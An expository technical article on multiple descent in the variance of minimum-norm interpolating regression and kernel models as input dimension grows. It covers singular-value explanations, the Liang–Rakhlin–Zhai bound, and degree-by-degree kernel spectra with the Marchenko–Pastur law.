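# Multiple descent in the variance of interpolating models as input dimension grows

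## Why a model that fits noisy data exactly has a variance peak

Multiple descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data has two or more peaks as the input dimension, the number of training samples or the number of parameters grows. It generalizes double descent, the better-known pattern with one peak. Textbooks long taught a U-shaped curve, in which a model with few parameters misses structure in the data, a model with many parameters fits the noise as well, and the best model lies somewhere between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended that curve past the point at which the model reproduces its training labels exactly. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a growing number of randomly generated features. With 10,000 features, the classifier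 had no predictive ability. With more features, its error fell below the bottom of the U.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced the single peak to experiments by Vallet and co-workers in 1989, a theoretical result by Opper and co-workers in 1990, and curves on real data that Duin published in 2000. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, found that the variance of a kernel method peaks repeatedly as the input dimension grows. The single peak and the repeated ones share a mechanism, which is easiest to see in linear regression.

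### Fitting every label, noise included

Suppose each of n training samples consists of a vector x of p features and a label y = x·β + ε, where the coefficients β are unknown and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The design matrix X has one row per sample and one column per feature, so we can write the n equations together as y = Xβ + ε. Regression chooses a coefficient vector b that makes Xb close to y.

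With fewer features than samples, generally no b fits every label, and least squares picks the b with the smallest sum of squared errors. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, the model has just enough coefficients to satisfy n equations, so barring coincidences exactly one b fits all the labels, noise included. Beyond the threshold infinitely many do, and the result depends on which one the fitting procedure returns. The usual choice is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm interpolant, which is given by b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

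The minimum-norm interpolant is a natural choice for two reasons. First, it is the limit of ridge regression, a standard guard against overfitting, which minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The ridge solution converges to the minimum-norm interpolant as λ goes to zero, which is why statisticians also call it the ridgeless solution. Second, gradient descent started from b = 0 converges to the same solution, because every step adds a combination of the rows of X, and the space those rows span contains only one exact fit. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses the second fact to connect regression with neural networks. When a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, its output is nearly linear in the change of the weights, and training amounts to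 minimum-norm regression on a large set of fixed features. The connection does not cover networks that learn their features as they train.

The test error of a fitted b is the squared gap between x·b and x·β, averaged over new inputs x. This leaves out the noise in the new label, which no model can predict. If we hold the design matrix fixed and average the test error over many fits, each with freshly drawn label noise, it splits into bias and variance. Bias is the squared gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is the average squared deviation of the predictions from their own average, and it would be zero if the labels had no noise. When p is at most n and the true relationship is linear, the bias is zero. Once p exceeds n, the training data carry information about β only within the n-dimensional space spanned by the rows, and any part of β outside that space adds bias.

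### Small singular values multiply the noise

The singular value decomposition describes X through a set of perpendicular directions vᵣ in feature space. Each direction comes with a pattern uᵣ across the training samples and a singular value sᵣ, which measures how far the training inputs spread along vᵣ. To match a label pattern uᵣ by moving along vᵣ, the model has to divide by sᵣ. The derivation in ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* gives the contribution of the noise to the prediction at a new input x:

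Σᵣ (1/sᵣ) · (x·vᵣ) · (uᵣ·ε)

The same expression holds on both sides of the threshold. Each term is large only if the training data vary little along some direction, the new input has a component along that direction, and the noise contains the matching pattern. If the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and each with variance 1, then squaring and averaging over noise and new inputs gives a variance of σ² Σᵣ 1/sᵣ². One very small singular value sᵣ can dominate this sum.

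Two samples are enough to show the effect. Suppose the true coefficients are zero, so the labels, 0.5 and −0.5, are pure noise.

- With one feature, equal to 1 for both samples, least squares gives the coefficient 0. The noise cancels.
- Add a second feature, equal to 0 for the first sample and 0.1 for the second. Now p = n = 2, and the only exact fit has coefficients 0.5 and −10, because a difference of 0.1 in the feature must account for a difference of 1 in the labels. At a new input with features 0 and 1, the model predicts −10 where the truth is 0.
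- Add a third feature, equal to 1 and −1. The minimum-norm fit has coefficients of about 0.001, −0.025 and 0.499. It still reproduces both labels exactly, but the third feature separates the two samples widely, so small coefficients suffice.

The smallest singular value is 1.41 with one feature, 0.07 with two, and 1.41 with three. With two features, the model multiplied the noise by the inverse of that value, about 14.

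The dip in this example follows from a theorem in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) that holds for any matrix X and any added column. Adding a column can only lower the smallest singular value or leave it unchanged while X has fewer columns than rows, and can only raise it or leave it unchanged once X has at least as many columns as rows. So as features are added, the smallest singular value is at its lowest when X is square.

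ICLR Blogposts also tested the three factors by removing them one at a time. Linear regression had a spike in test error at the threshold on three real datasets (California house prices, diabetes progression and life expectancy) and one synthetic dataset. Deleting small singular values shrank or removed the spike, as did confining the test inputs to the leading directions of the training data and replacing the labels with the predictions of the best linear model. The label replacement bears on what counts as noise, which here includes nonlinear structure that a linear model cannot express and the influence of a feature missing from the table, because both are multiplied by 1/sᵣ just as random error is.

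Ridge regression changes the first factor from 1/sᵣ to sᵣ/(sᵣ² + nλ), which caps the multiplier for weak directions and hardly changes it for strong ones. In the two-feature example, a penalty with nλ = 0.05 reduces the weak direction's multiplier from 14 to 1.3 and the strong direction's only from 0.71 to 0.69. In experiments on synthetic and real data in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a small ridge penalty removed the peak. Early stopping and stochastic gradient descent have a similar damping effect, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

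### The height of the peak

The size of Σᵣ 1/sᵣ² can be estimated geometrically. Below the threshold, it equals the sum, over the columns of X, of one over the squared distance from each column to the span of the others. If the entries of X are independent with variance 1, each column has squared length about n, and its squared distance to the span of the other p − 1 columns is about n − p. The sum over p columns is therefore roughly p/(n − p). Above the threshold, the same argument applies to the rows. Each row has squared length about p, and its squared distance to the span of the other rows is about p − n, so the sum over n rows is roughly n/(p − n).

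Hastie and colleagues give the corresponding limits for the proportional regime, in which n and p both grow while the ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. For isotropic features and noise variance 1, the variance tends to

γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and 1/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The first formula also holds for correlated features, within mild conditions, whereas the second needs the isotropic assumption. For Gaussian features Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, obtained exact averages at finite sizes, p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. With n = 100 the two sets of formulas give:

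| Features p | Ratio γ | Variance, limit formula | Variance, exact Gaussian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1000 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At p = 99, 100 and 101 the exact average is infinite. Any single dataset still gives a finite error, but nearly singular matrices occur often enough, and increase the error enough, that the average over datasets diverges. At p = 1000 the model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its variance is a ninth of what it was with 50 features. The 100 rows are then long and nearly perpendicular, so every singular value is close to √1000 and the noise is spread over many small coefficients.

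A model with low variance can still have a high test error if its bias is large. In the isotropic setting, the bias above the threshold tends to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ). If ‖β‖² is 5, the total test error is 1 at p = 50, 3.5 at p = 200 and 4.6 at p = 1000, compared with 5 for a model that always predicts zero.

*High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) objects that changing γ in most of the linear analysis by Hastie and colleagues changes the prediction problem along with the model, since a target that depends on 200 features differs from one that depends on 50. The objection is fair, but the peak also appears when the problem stays the same. Belkin, Hsu and Xu fixed a target that depends on 100 features and let the model use a random subset of p of them, so the unused features acted as extra noise. With 40 samples, a total signal strength of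 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the expected squared error in predicting a new noisy label is 1.04 with no features, about 1.7 with 20, infinite around 40, and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model fits its training data perfectly and has a lower expected error than every smaller one.

According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the peak has been explained rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but a full theory for neural networks is still missing.

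### Kernels as regression on many features

In the examples so far, the features were the inputs themselves or a subset of them. A kernel method instead uses features computed from the inputs, so from here on the input dimension d and the number of features p are different quantities. A kernel k(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of their feature vectors, so we can do regression on the features without computing them. The minimum-norm interpolant is f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y, where K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k(x, X) lists the kernel values between the new input x and each training input. K replaces XXᵀ, and its small eigenvalues are the squares of the feature matrix's small singular values.

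Liang and colleagues studied inner-product kernels, which have the form k(x, z) = h(x·z/d) for some smooth function h. Take h(t) = exp(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + … and read the series term by term. The constant 1 is a single feature. The term t = x·z/d contains the d coordinates. For the quadratic term, suppose d = 2. Then

(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²,

which is the dot product of the vector (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with its counterpart for z. In general the term tʳ stands for all products of r coordinates, repeats allowed. Their number, N(d, r), is about dʳ/r! when d is large. For d = 10 the exact counts at degrees 1 to 4 are 10, 55, 220 and 715; for d = 100, degree 2 alone has 5,050 features and degree 3 has 171,700.

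The division by d determines how much weight these features receive. For an input whose squared length is d, the exponential kernel gives k(x, x) = e ≈ 2.72. Degrees 0 and 1 each contribute 1 to this total, degree 2 contributes 1/2 and degree 3 contributes 1/6, regardless of d. But the degree-2 contribution is split among 55 features when d = 10 and 5,050 when d = 100. A feature with a tiny weight needs a large coefficient to affect the fit, and the minimum-norm rule penalizes large coefficients. The interpolant therefore fits as much of the labels as it can with low-degree features and fits the rest with high-degree ones.

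The exponential series has infinitely many terms, so this kernel has infinitely many features and can fit any labels on distinct training inputs. The table above, which would give zero variance for infinitely many features, does not apply here because the formula 1/(γ − 1) assumes features of equal weight, and this kernel's features have very unequal weights.

### What the horizontal axis measures, and how to count peaks

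Whether a curve has a peak depends on what varies along it. Four choices are common in the literature.

The first possible axis is p, with n and d fixed, so the model grows while the data stay the same, as in the experiments on handwritten digits. Loog and colleagues call the resulting plots feature curves. The second is n, with d fixed, which gives a learning curve. More data can hurt along this axis, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 100 isotropic features, going from 50 samples to 90 raises the variance from 1 to 9, because the sample size gets closer to the number of features. The third is the ratio p/n, which combines the first two axes and suits the proportional regime.

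The fourth is d, with n fixed, and Liang and colleagues found their peaks along this axis. In plain linear regression, varying d is the same as varying p. With an inner-product kernel, p stays infinite as d rises, but the number and weight of the features change at every degree from 1 upwards.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, showed that past p = n the minimum-norm fit is identical to ordinary least squares on n directions, which the procedure builds from the features without using the labels. Increasing p therefore adds fitted directions up to n, and after that only improves the n directions. When Curth and colleagues switched between these two kinds of growth at a different point, the peak moved away from p = n, and when they switched repeatedly they got several peaks. They conclude that double descent in these models does not contradict the classical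 U-shaped curve, which returns if the horizontal axis shows an effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. That seems right as an interpretation of the axis, but someone who adds features to an unpenalised regression still gets the same small singular values at p = n.

Researchers count peaks and descents differently. Double descent usually means one peak with a descent on either side, although the isotropic variance curve has no first descent and rises from the start. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, accordingly describe a curve with two peaks as triple descent. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, define a local maximum as a dimension whose error exceeds that of both neighbours, and set the error at dimension zero to minus infinity. Under this definition, a curve that only falls has one maximum,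 at its left end, and a double descent curve has two. It is safer to compare the number of separate interior peaks, which is one for double descent and two or more for multiple descent.

In each regression above, the number of features passes the number of samples n once, the matrix comes close to singular once, and the variance has one peak. The exponential kernel has infinitely many features from the start, so their number never passes n, and the several peaks in its variance curve need another explanation.

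## The first result: a variance bound that rises and falls as input dimension grows

The exponential kernel has infinitely many features, but only about d^r/r! of them have degree r. If n stays fixed while d grows, the cubic features outnumber the samples at a fairly small d, the quadratic features at a larger d, and the linear features only once d passes n. Liang and colleagues bounded the variance one degree at a time, and their bound rises whenever n comes close to a power of d.

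### The setting

The training inputs are independent, and the d coordinates of each input are drawn independently from the same distribution P. Each label is f\*(x) plus noise, where f\* is the unknown target function. For simplicity, let the noise have variance 1. The kernel is k(x, z) = h(x·z/d), where h(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … has no negative coefficients. The estimator is the minimum-norm interpolant.

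Liang and colleagues set the input dimension to d = n^α, where n is the sample size and α is between 0 and 1, and let n grow while α stays fixed. Unless 1/α is a whole number, n lies strictly between d^r and d^(r+1) for some whole number r. With 5,000 samples, α = 0.8 gives d ≈ 910 and r = 1, while α = 0.4 gives d ≈ 30 and r = 2.

The variance bound requires P to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. P must also take infinitely many values. This rules out coordinates that are always 1 or −1, because x₁² would then always equal 1 and duplicate the constant feature.

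### The bound, worked for 5,000 samples

When n is much larger than d^r and much smaller than d^(r+1), then with high probability over the training inputs

variance ≤ C · (d^r/n + n/d^(r+1)).

The constant C depends on r, the kernel and P, but not on n or d. The theorem also requires the coefficients a₁ to a_r to be positive, along with at least one coefficient beyond degree 2r + 2. The exponential kernel meets both conditions.

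Both terms resemble the linear regression formulas for isotropic features, with γ = p/n. Far below the interpolation threshold, the variance γ/(1 − γ) is close to p/n, and far above it, the variance 1/(γ − 1) is close to n/p. Substituting p = d^r into p/n gives the term d^r/n, and substituting p = d^(r+1) into n/p gives the term n/d^(r+1). There are far fewer features of degree r than samples and far more features of degree r + 1, and both kinds add variance.

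Substituting d = n^α turns the terms into n^(rα−1) and n^(1−(r+1)α). For large n the term with the larger exponent dominates, so the sum is of order n^(−β), with

β = min{(r+1)α − 1, 1 − rα}.

At α = 1/r and α = 1/(r+1) the exponent β is zero and the bound is merely a constant. In between, β is largest at α = 1/(r + ½), where the two terms are equal and β = 1/(2r+1). With C set to 1, the bound for n = 5000 looks like this:

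| Dimension d | r | d^r/n | n/d^(r+1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| 292 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.347 | 0.37 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.992 | 1.01 |
| 45 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.055 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.080 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.060 | 1.04 |

For n = 5000, the bound peaks near d = 5000, 71 and 17, which are n, n^(1/2) and n^(1/3). The valleys lie near d = 292, 30 and 11, where the rates are n^(−1/3) ≈ 0.06, n^(−1/5) ≈ 0.18 and n^(−1/7) ≈ 0.30. So the best attainable rate gets worse as the dimension falls. This fits Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), who proved that for the Laplace kernel in a fixed dimension, the error of the minimum-norm interpolant does not go to zero as n grows.

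The table is a guide to the exponents, not a forecast of the variance. C may differ from one r to the next, so heights in different ranges are not comparable. The theorem also excludes the peaks themselves, because its conditions fail when n is close to a power of d. In addition, the bound uses d^r in place of the feature count N(d, r). At n = 5000, d^2 matches n near d = 71 and d^3 matches n near d = 17, but the number of quadratic features matches n near d = 100 and the number of cubic features near d = 30. Exact formulas later put the peaks where the feature counts match n, so at this sample size the bound has a valley about where the variance has its third peak.

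### Why the high degrees contribute n/d^(r+1)

Noise affects the prediction at a new input x through the term k(x, X)K⁻¹ε. For noise of variance 1, the average square of this term is ‖K⁻¹k(X, x)‖², which the proof then averages over x. The size of this squared norm depends on how similar x is to the training inputs and how strongly K⁻¹ magnifies those similarities.

To estimate the similarities, assume that the coordinates have mean zero and variance 1. For a training input xⱼ, the product xⱼ·x is a sum of d independent terms and has size about √d. So xⱼ·x/d has size about 1/√d, and its i-th power has size about d^(−i/2). The degree-i part of the vector k(X, x), written vᵢ, has n entries of this size, so its squared length is about n/d^i.

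K⁻¹ magnifies strongly only if K has small eigenvalues. Let m be a degree above 2r + 2 with a positive coefficient a_m, and consider the part of K that comes from this degree. Its diagonal entries are a_m(‖xⱼ‖²/d)^m, which is close to a_m because ‖xⱼ‖² is close to d. Its off-diagonal entries, of which there are fewer than n², have size about d^(−m/2). The square root of their summed squares is therefore at most about n·d^(−m/2), which is below d^(−1/2) because n is below d^(r+1) and m is at least 2r + 3. Entries this small barely change the eigenvalues, so in high dimension the degree-m part is close to a constant times the identity matrix. The parts from other degrees have no negative eigenvalues, so adding them cannot lower the eigenvalues, and every eigenvalue of K is at least some positive constant.

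A ridge penalty also adds a constant times the identity to K, so the high degrees act as a penalty even though the explicit penalty is zero. Liang and Rakhlin (2018) had already used this effect in *Just Interpolate* for dimensions proportional to the sample size. In that setting, the kernel matrix is close to that of a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity. For coordinates with data variance 1, the multiple is h(1) − h(0) − h′(0), which is 0.72 for the exponential kernel and 0 for a linear one. Liang and Rakhlin called the effect implicit regularization and traced it to the curvature of h.

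Because the eigenvalues of K are bounded away from zero, K⁻¹ can stretch a vector by at most a constant factor. The parts of k(X, x) with degree above r have a combined squared length of about n/d^(r+1), because the lowest of these degrees dominates. These two facts give the second term of the bound.

### Why the low degrees contribute d^r/n

For degrees up to r, the same argument would give far too large an estimate. With n = 5000 and d = 292, the linear part of k(X, x) has a squared length of about 17, while the bound allows only 0.06. The proof closes this gap by using the fact that K is much larger than a constant along the relevant directions.

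The entries of vᵢ are the values that one polynomial of degree i takes at the training inputs. On vectors of this kind, the eigenvalues of K are at least of order n/d^i, so K⁻¹ shrinks them by a factor of about d^i/n. The squared length falls from n/d^i to

(d^i/n)² · n/d^i = d^i/n.

For the linear part in the example, that is 292/5000 = 0.058. In the sum over degrees 0 to r, the highest degree dominates, so the total is of order d^r/n.

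The eigenvalue bound, which Liang and colleagues call restricted lower isometry, is the paper's main technical result. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths, but this result only bounds lengths from below, and only for polynomials up to degree r. Let K₍≤ᵢ₎ be the part of the kernel matrix that comes from degrees 0 to i. Then K₍≤ᵢ₎/n has as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are monomials of degree at most i in d variables, and each is at least a constant times d^(−i). For example, when d = 30 and i = 2, there are 496 nonzero eigenvalues, each at least of order 1/900.

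The proof requires showing that no suitably scaled polynomial is close to zero on nearly all the training inputs. Monomials are awkward for this because some are correlated, such as x₁² and the constant 1. Liang and colleagues therefore switch to polynomials that are uncorrelated under P (for a standard normal coordinate, the first three are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2). They show that the matrix for this change of basis and its inverse stay bounded as d grows, so the switch weakens the bound by only a constant factor.

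For a single polynomial f they then use a small-ball argument, which shows that f(x)² exceeds a fixed fraction of its average with at least some constant probability. It rests on the Paley–Zygmund inequality: for θ between 0 and 1,

P(f² > θ·E f²) ≥ (1 − θ)² · (E f²)² / E f⁴.

If f is linear in standard normal coordinates, E f⁴ = 3(E f²)², so taking θ = 1/2 shows that f² is at least half its mean with probability at least 1/12. For higher degrees, a lemma shows that E f⁴ is at most a constant times (E f²)², where the constant depends on the degree but not on d. So, except with probability exponentially small in n, f² is comparable to its mean on a fixed fraction of the training inputs. The other inputs cannot reduce the sum, because squares are never negative. The small-ball approach, which Koltchinskii and Mendelson developed, can therefore bound the average over the training inputs from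 below without controlling rare, very large values.

The last step extends the result from one polynomial to all of them. The possible coefficient vectors form a sphere in roughly d^r dimensions. Liang and colleagues cover the sphere with a finite grid, apply the single-polynomial result at each grid point, and show that f² changes little between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the sphere, so n must exceed d^r by more than a factor of log d to keep the sum of the failure probabilities small. This is why the theorem does not cover the peak at n = d^r.

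### More samples at a fixed dimension

The same bound also varies with sample size when the dimension is fixed. For d = 50 and n between 50 and 2,500, it is 50/n + n/2500 up to the constant. This expression equals 0.28 at n = 354 and 1.02 at n = 2,500, so about seven times as much data makes the bound almost four times as large.

At 354 samples, the model has seven samples for each linear feature and has averaged out most of the noise in the linear part. It still has to fit each label exactly, and it does this with higher-degree features, which add some noise to its predictions on new inputs. The quadratic similarity (xⱼ·x/d)² between a training input and a new one is about 1/d, or 0.02. Squaring this and summing over n noisy labels gives a contribution of n/d², which is 0.14 for 354 labels and 1 for 2,500. The extra samples do little for the linear part, while the noise from the quadratic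 part builds up. The model can estimate the quadratic features only when n is well above their number, and the bound then falls back to 0.28 near n = 17,700. In general, the valleys along this axis lie at n = d^(r+½), where the bound is of order 1/√d.

The n/d^(r+1) term appears only when the model has enough high-degree features to interpolate. If all kernel coefficients above some degree q ≤ r are zero, the kernel is polynomial and the theorem gives C·d^q/n with no second term, so more data only lowers the bound. Such a kernel has finitely many features, and once n exceeds their number it can no longer fit arbitrary noisy labels. With d = 30 and q = 2 there are 496 features, so fitting 5,000 samples is ordinary least squares far below the interpolation threshold.

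Interpreting the bound at fixed d needs some care, because the theorem lets n and d grow together. Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang (2024), in *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications*, point out that changing d also changes the input distribution, the function space and the target. They pose as an open question whether multiple descent can be proved with d fixed. The example with d = 50 avoids this difficulty because it compares the bound at two sample sizes for one problem, but the theorem gives no threshold for d above which its constants are reliable.

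### The simulation

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai also computed the variance numerically for n = 5000 and plotted it against log d, marking the predicted peaks. In the published version of the work, *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (2020), they report that the peaks lie where the theory predicts.

The simulation is more direct evidence for multiple descent than the theorem, because it measures the variance itself rather than an upper bound on it. But it uses only one sample size, and on its logarithmic axis the d = 71 predicted from d² = n lies close to the d = 100 predicted from the number of quadratic features. The simulation therefore supports the existence of several peaks better than it supports any particular formula for their locations.

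### The bias and the condition on the target

To bound the total error, Liang and colleagues also bound the bias in a second theorem. It assumes that the target f\*(x) is the mean of k(x, z)ρ(z) over random inputs z, for some function ρ of bounded size. Then the bias is at most a constant times the average of ‖K⁻¹k(X, x)‖², plus a term of order 1/n. The total error then has the same rate n^(−β) as the variance.

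The proof approximates f\* by averaging k(x, xⱼ)ρ(xⱼ) over the n training inputs instead of over all inputs. This approximation is a combination of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, so the interpolant reproduces it exactly. That leaves only the difference between f\* and the approximation, which is about 1/√n at each training input. The squared differences sum to a constant over the n inputs, and the interpolant magnifies them no more than it magnifies noise.

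If ρ has bounded size, the condition on f\* forces it to be nearly constant in high dimension. For centred coordinates with data variance 1, averaging against the kernel multiplies a linear function by a₁/d and shrinks a function of degree i by a factor of order d^i. The linear part of f\* is therefore at most of order 1/d and the quadratic part at most of order 1/d². A model that always predicts the average label would have an error of order 1/d² + 1/n, which is smaller than n^(−β) everywhere in the range. The bias theorem is correct, but it covers only targets with almost nothing to learn, so the variance bound is the substantive part of the result.

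Without label noise, only the bias remains. The bound in the bias theorem does not depend on the noise level, so it has the same peaks in the noiseless case, but the proof does not show that the bias itself has peaks.

### Neural tangent kernels

Training a network so wide that its weights barely move amounts to minimum-norm regression on fixed features, and the kernel that belongs to those features is called the neural tangent kernel. For a network with one hidden layer it depends on the angle between two inputs through the function

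U(t) = 3t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²),

where t is the cosine of the angle. This is not quite of the form h(x·z/d), but in high dimension the length of every input is close to √d, so dividing by the lengths changes little. Liang and colleagues extend the variance bound to such kernels at the price of a logarithm: when n lies between d^r log d and d^(r+1)/log d, the bound is of order d^r/n + n log d/d^(r+1).

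In the extension, the bound rises where the variance does not. The power series of U(t) has no odd powers other than t, because π − arccos t equals π/2 + arcsin t and t·arcsin t is even. The kernel therefore has no cubic features. The extension's bound still rises to a constant near n = d³, but repeating the proof without the cubic part gives a bound of d²/n + n/d⁴ for all n between d² and d⁴. At n = d³ this equals 2/d, or 0.04 for d = 50.

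### What the theorem left open

As the example shows, an upper bound can have peaks that the variance lacks. The main gap in the 2019 result is that Liang and colleagues had no matching lower bound. They called finding one a challenging open problem and wrote that, without it, they could not tell whether the pattern generalizes double descent. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection. Exact formulas for the variance and Chen and colleagues' own construction for linear regression have since resolved it.

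The theorem also does not show how high the peaks are. Near them, it bounds the variance only by a constant, whose value the proof does not give. The theorem covers only the interpolant, with no explicit penalty, so it does not predict how much ridge regression or early stopping would flatten the curve.

### Dates, titles and credit

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai posted *On the Risk of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry of Kernels* on 27 August 2019. The abstract described upper bounds with a multiple-descent shape but mentioned no experiment. They posted a revision on 3 February 2020, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory that July. By then, they had changed "Risk" to "Multiple Descent" in the title and mentioned the empirical evidence in the abstract.

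Earlier work had covered the two ends of the range of α. In his talk slides *Theory for Minimum Norm Interpolation*, Liang assigns α = 1 to his 2018 paper with Rakhlin and α = 0 to Rakhlin and Zhai's result in fixed dimension. For general α he lists a 2019 paper by Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, with the note "stair-case". According to *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, Ghorbani and co-workers showed that kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree l when n = d^l. They were thus studying which part of the target a kernel can learn, and the powers of d that matter are those at which the variance bound peaks. Liang and colleagues call the work concurrent and note that it implies a similar lower bound on eigenvalues under somewhat different assumptions about the data.

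Later papers divide the credit differently. Gavrilopoulos and colleagues credit Ghorbani and colleagues with demonstrating multiple descent as n and d go to infinity, for inputs uniformly distributed on a sphere, and treat the bound by Liang and colleagues as the result for finite n and d. They describe the two setups as fundamentally different and give a single proof that covers both settings for polynomial kernels.

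Chen and colleagues credit the upper bound to Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai, but write that Liang and Rakhlin had shown multiple descent empirically in the 2018 paper. The experiments in that paper do not support the attribution. One set fits a Gaussian kernel to 45 pairs of handwritten digits and varies the ridge penalty. The interpolant, which has no penalty, had the lowest test error for all but one pair. The other set uses synthetic data, fixes n and d at a few values, such as n = 200 with d = 400, 1000, 2000 and 4000, and plots the error against a parameter that controls how unequal the data variance is across directions. Neither experiment traces the error along d, so neither could have shown repeated peaks in dimension. Judging from the papers, the bound with several peaks and the simulation of the variance are due to Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai.

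## The exact variance curve, one polynomial degree at a time

The upper bound does not show whether the variance actually rises near the powers of d, or by how much. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) and *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (Hu and Lu, 2022) answer both questions for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. They give formulas for the test error that become exact as n and d grow. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao et al., 2023), which shares authors with both papers, derives closely related formulas and checks them against simulations.

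### Splitting the kernel matrix by degree

We place the inputs on a sphere of radius √d, so the squares of each input's coordinates add up to d. This makes one combination of the quadratic features a copy of the constant feature. To avoid such overlaps, we can describe the polynomials of degree r by spherical harmonics, which are polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other and with every polynomial of lower degree, each scaled to have a mean square of 1. The number of spherical harmonics of degree r, written N(d,r), is d for degree 1, d(d+1)/2 − 1 for degree 2, and about dʳ/r! in general.

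An inner-product kernel gives the same weight to all spherical harmonics of the same degree. Let hᵣ² be the total weight of degree r, so each of its N(d,r) harmonics has weight hᵣ²/N(d,r). These totals add up to k(x, x) over all degrees. For the exponential kernel in high dimension, they are close to the Taylor coefficients 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on.

Suppose n is comparable to N(d,r) for one particular r, the critical degree, and let q = N(d,r)/n. Let Yᵣ be the table with one row per training input and one column per spherical harmonic of degree r. The kernel matrix K is a sum with one term per degree, and each degree falls into one of three cases.

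- Below the critical degree there are far more samples than features. The columns of the table are nearly perpendicular, and degree k adds N(d,k) eigenvalues close to n·hₖ²/N(d,k). These are large, so the model learns the corresponding features almost perfectly.
- Above the critical degree there are far more features than samples. The rows are nearly perpendicular, and degree k adds approximately hₖ² times the identity matrix.
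- At the critical degree neither approximation works, and the matrix YᵣYᵣᵀ stays random however large n and d become.

If λ is the amount that an explicit ridge penalty adds to the diagonal of K, and h₍>ᵣ₎² is the combined weight of all degrees above r, then

K + λI ≈ (large eigenvalues from the degrees below r) + (hᵣ²/N(d,r))·YᵣYᵣᵀ + (λ + h₍>ᵣ₎²)·I.

The effective ridge, λ + h₍>ᵣ₎², stays positive when λ is zero, as long as the kernel has some weight above degree r. For the exponential kernel with n = 5000, d = 99 and no explicit penalty, the critical degree is 2, because the number of quadratic features, 4,949, is close to n. K has one eigenvalue near 5,000 from the constant feature and 99 eigenvalues around 50 from the linear ones. The quadratic part gives eigenvalues between 0 and about 2, and the higher degrees add about 0.22 to every eigenvalue. When n is proportional to d, the critical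 degree is 1 and the effective ridge is e − 2 ≈ 0.72, which agrees with the implicit regularization that Liang and Rakhlin found.

A model that fits its training data exactly can still predict well because of the effective ridge. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point for linear models with very many parameters and little noise, where an interpolating model has the lowest test error. The same lectures show that the kernels of very wide fully connected networks are inner-product kernels when all inputs have the same length, so the split by degree applies to them too.

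### The Marchenko–Pastur law

What remains is the spectrum of the critical part. If Y is an n-by-N table of independent entries with mean zero and variance 1, and n and N grow with N/n fixed at q, then the histogram of the eigenvalues of YᵀY/n settles on a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its density is

μ_q(t) = √((b − t)(t − a)) / (2πqt) between a = (1 − √q)² and b = (1 + √q)².

If q is above 1, the spectrum also includes a fraction 1 − 1/q of eigenvalues that are exactly zero, because N columns with only n rows cannot all be independent.

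For q = 0.5 the eigenvalues lie between 0.09 and 2.9, and for q = 2 the nonzero ones lie between 0.17 and 5.8. At q = 1 the lower edge reaches zero and the density near zero is about 1/(π√t), so roughly 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. These small eigenvalues are the squares of the small singular values that cause the peak in linear regression.

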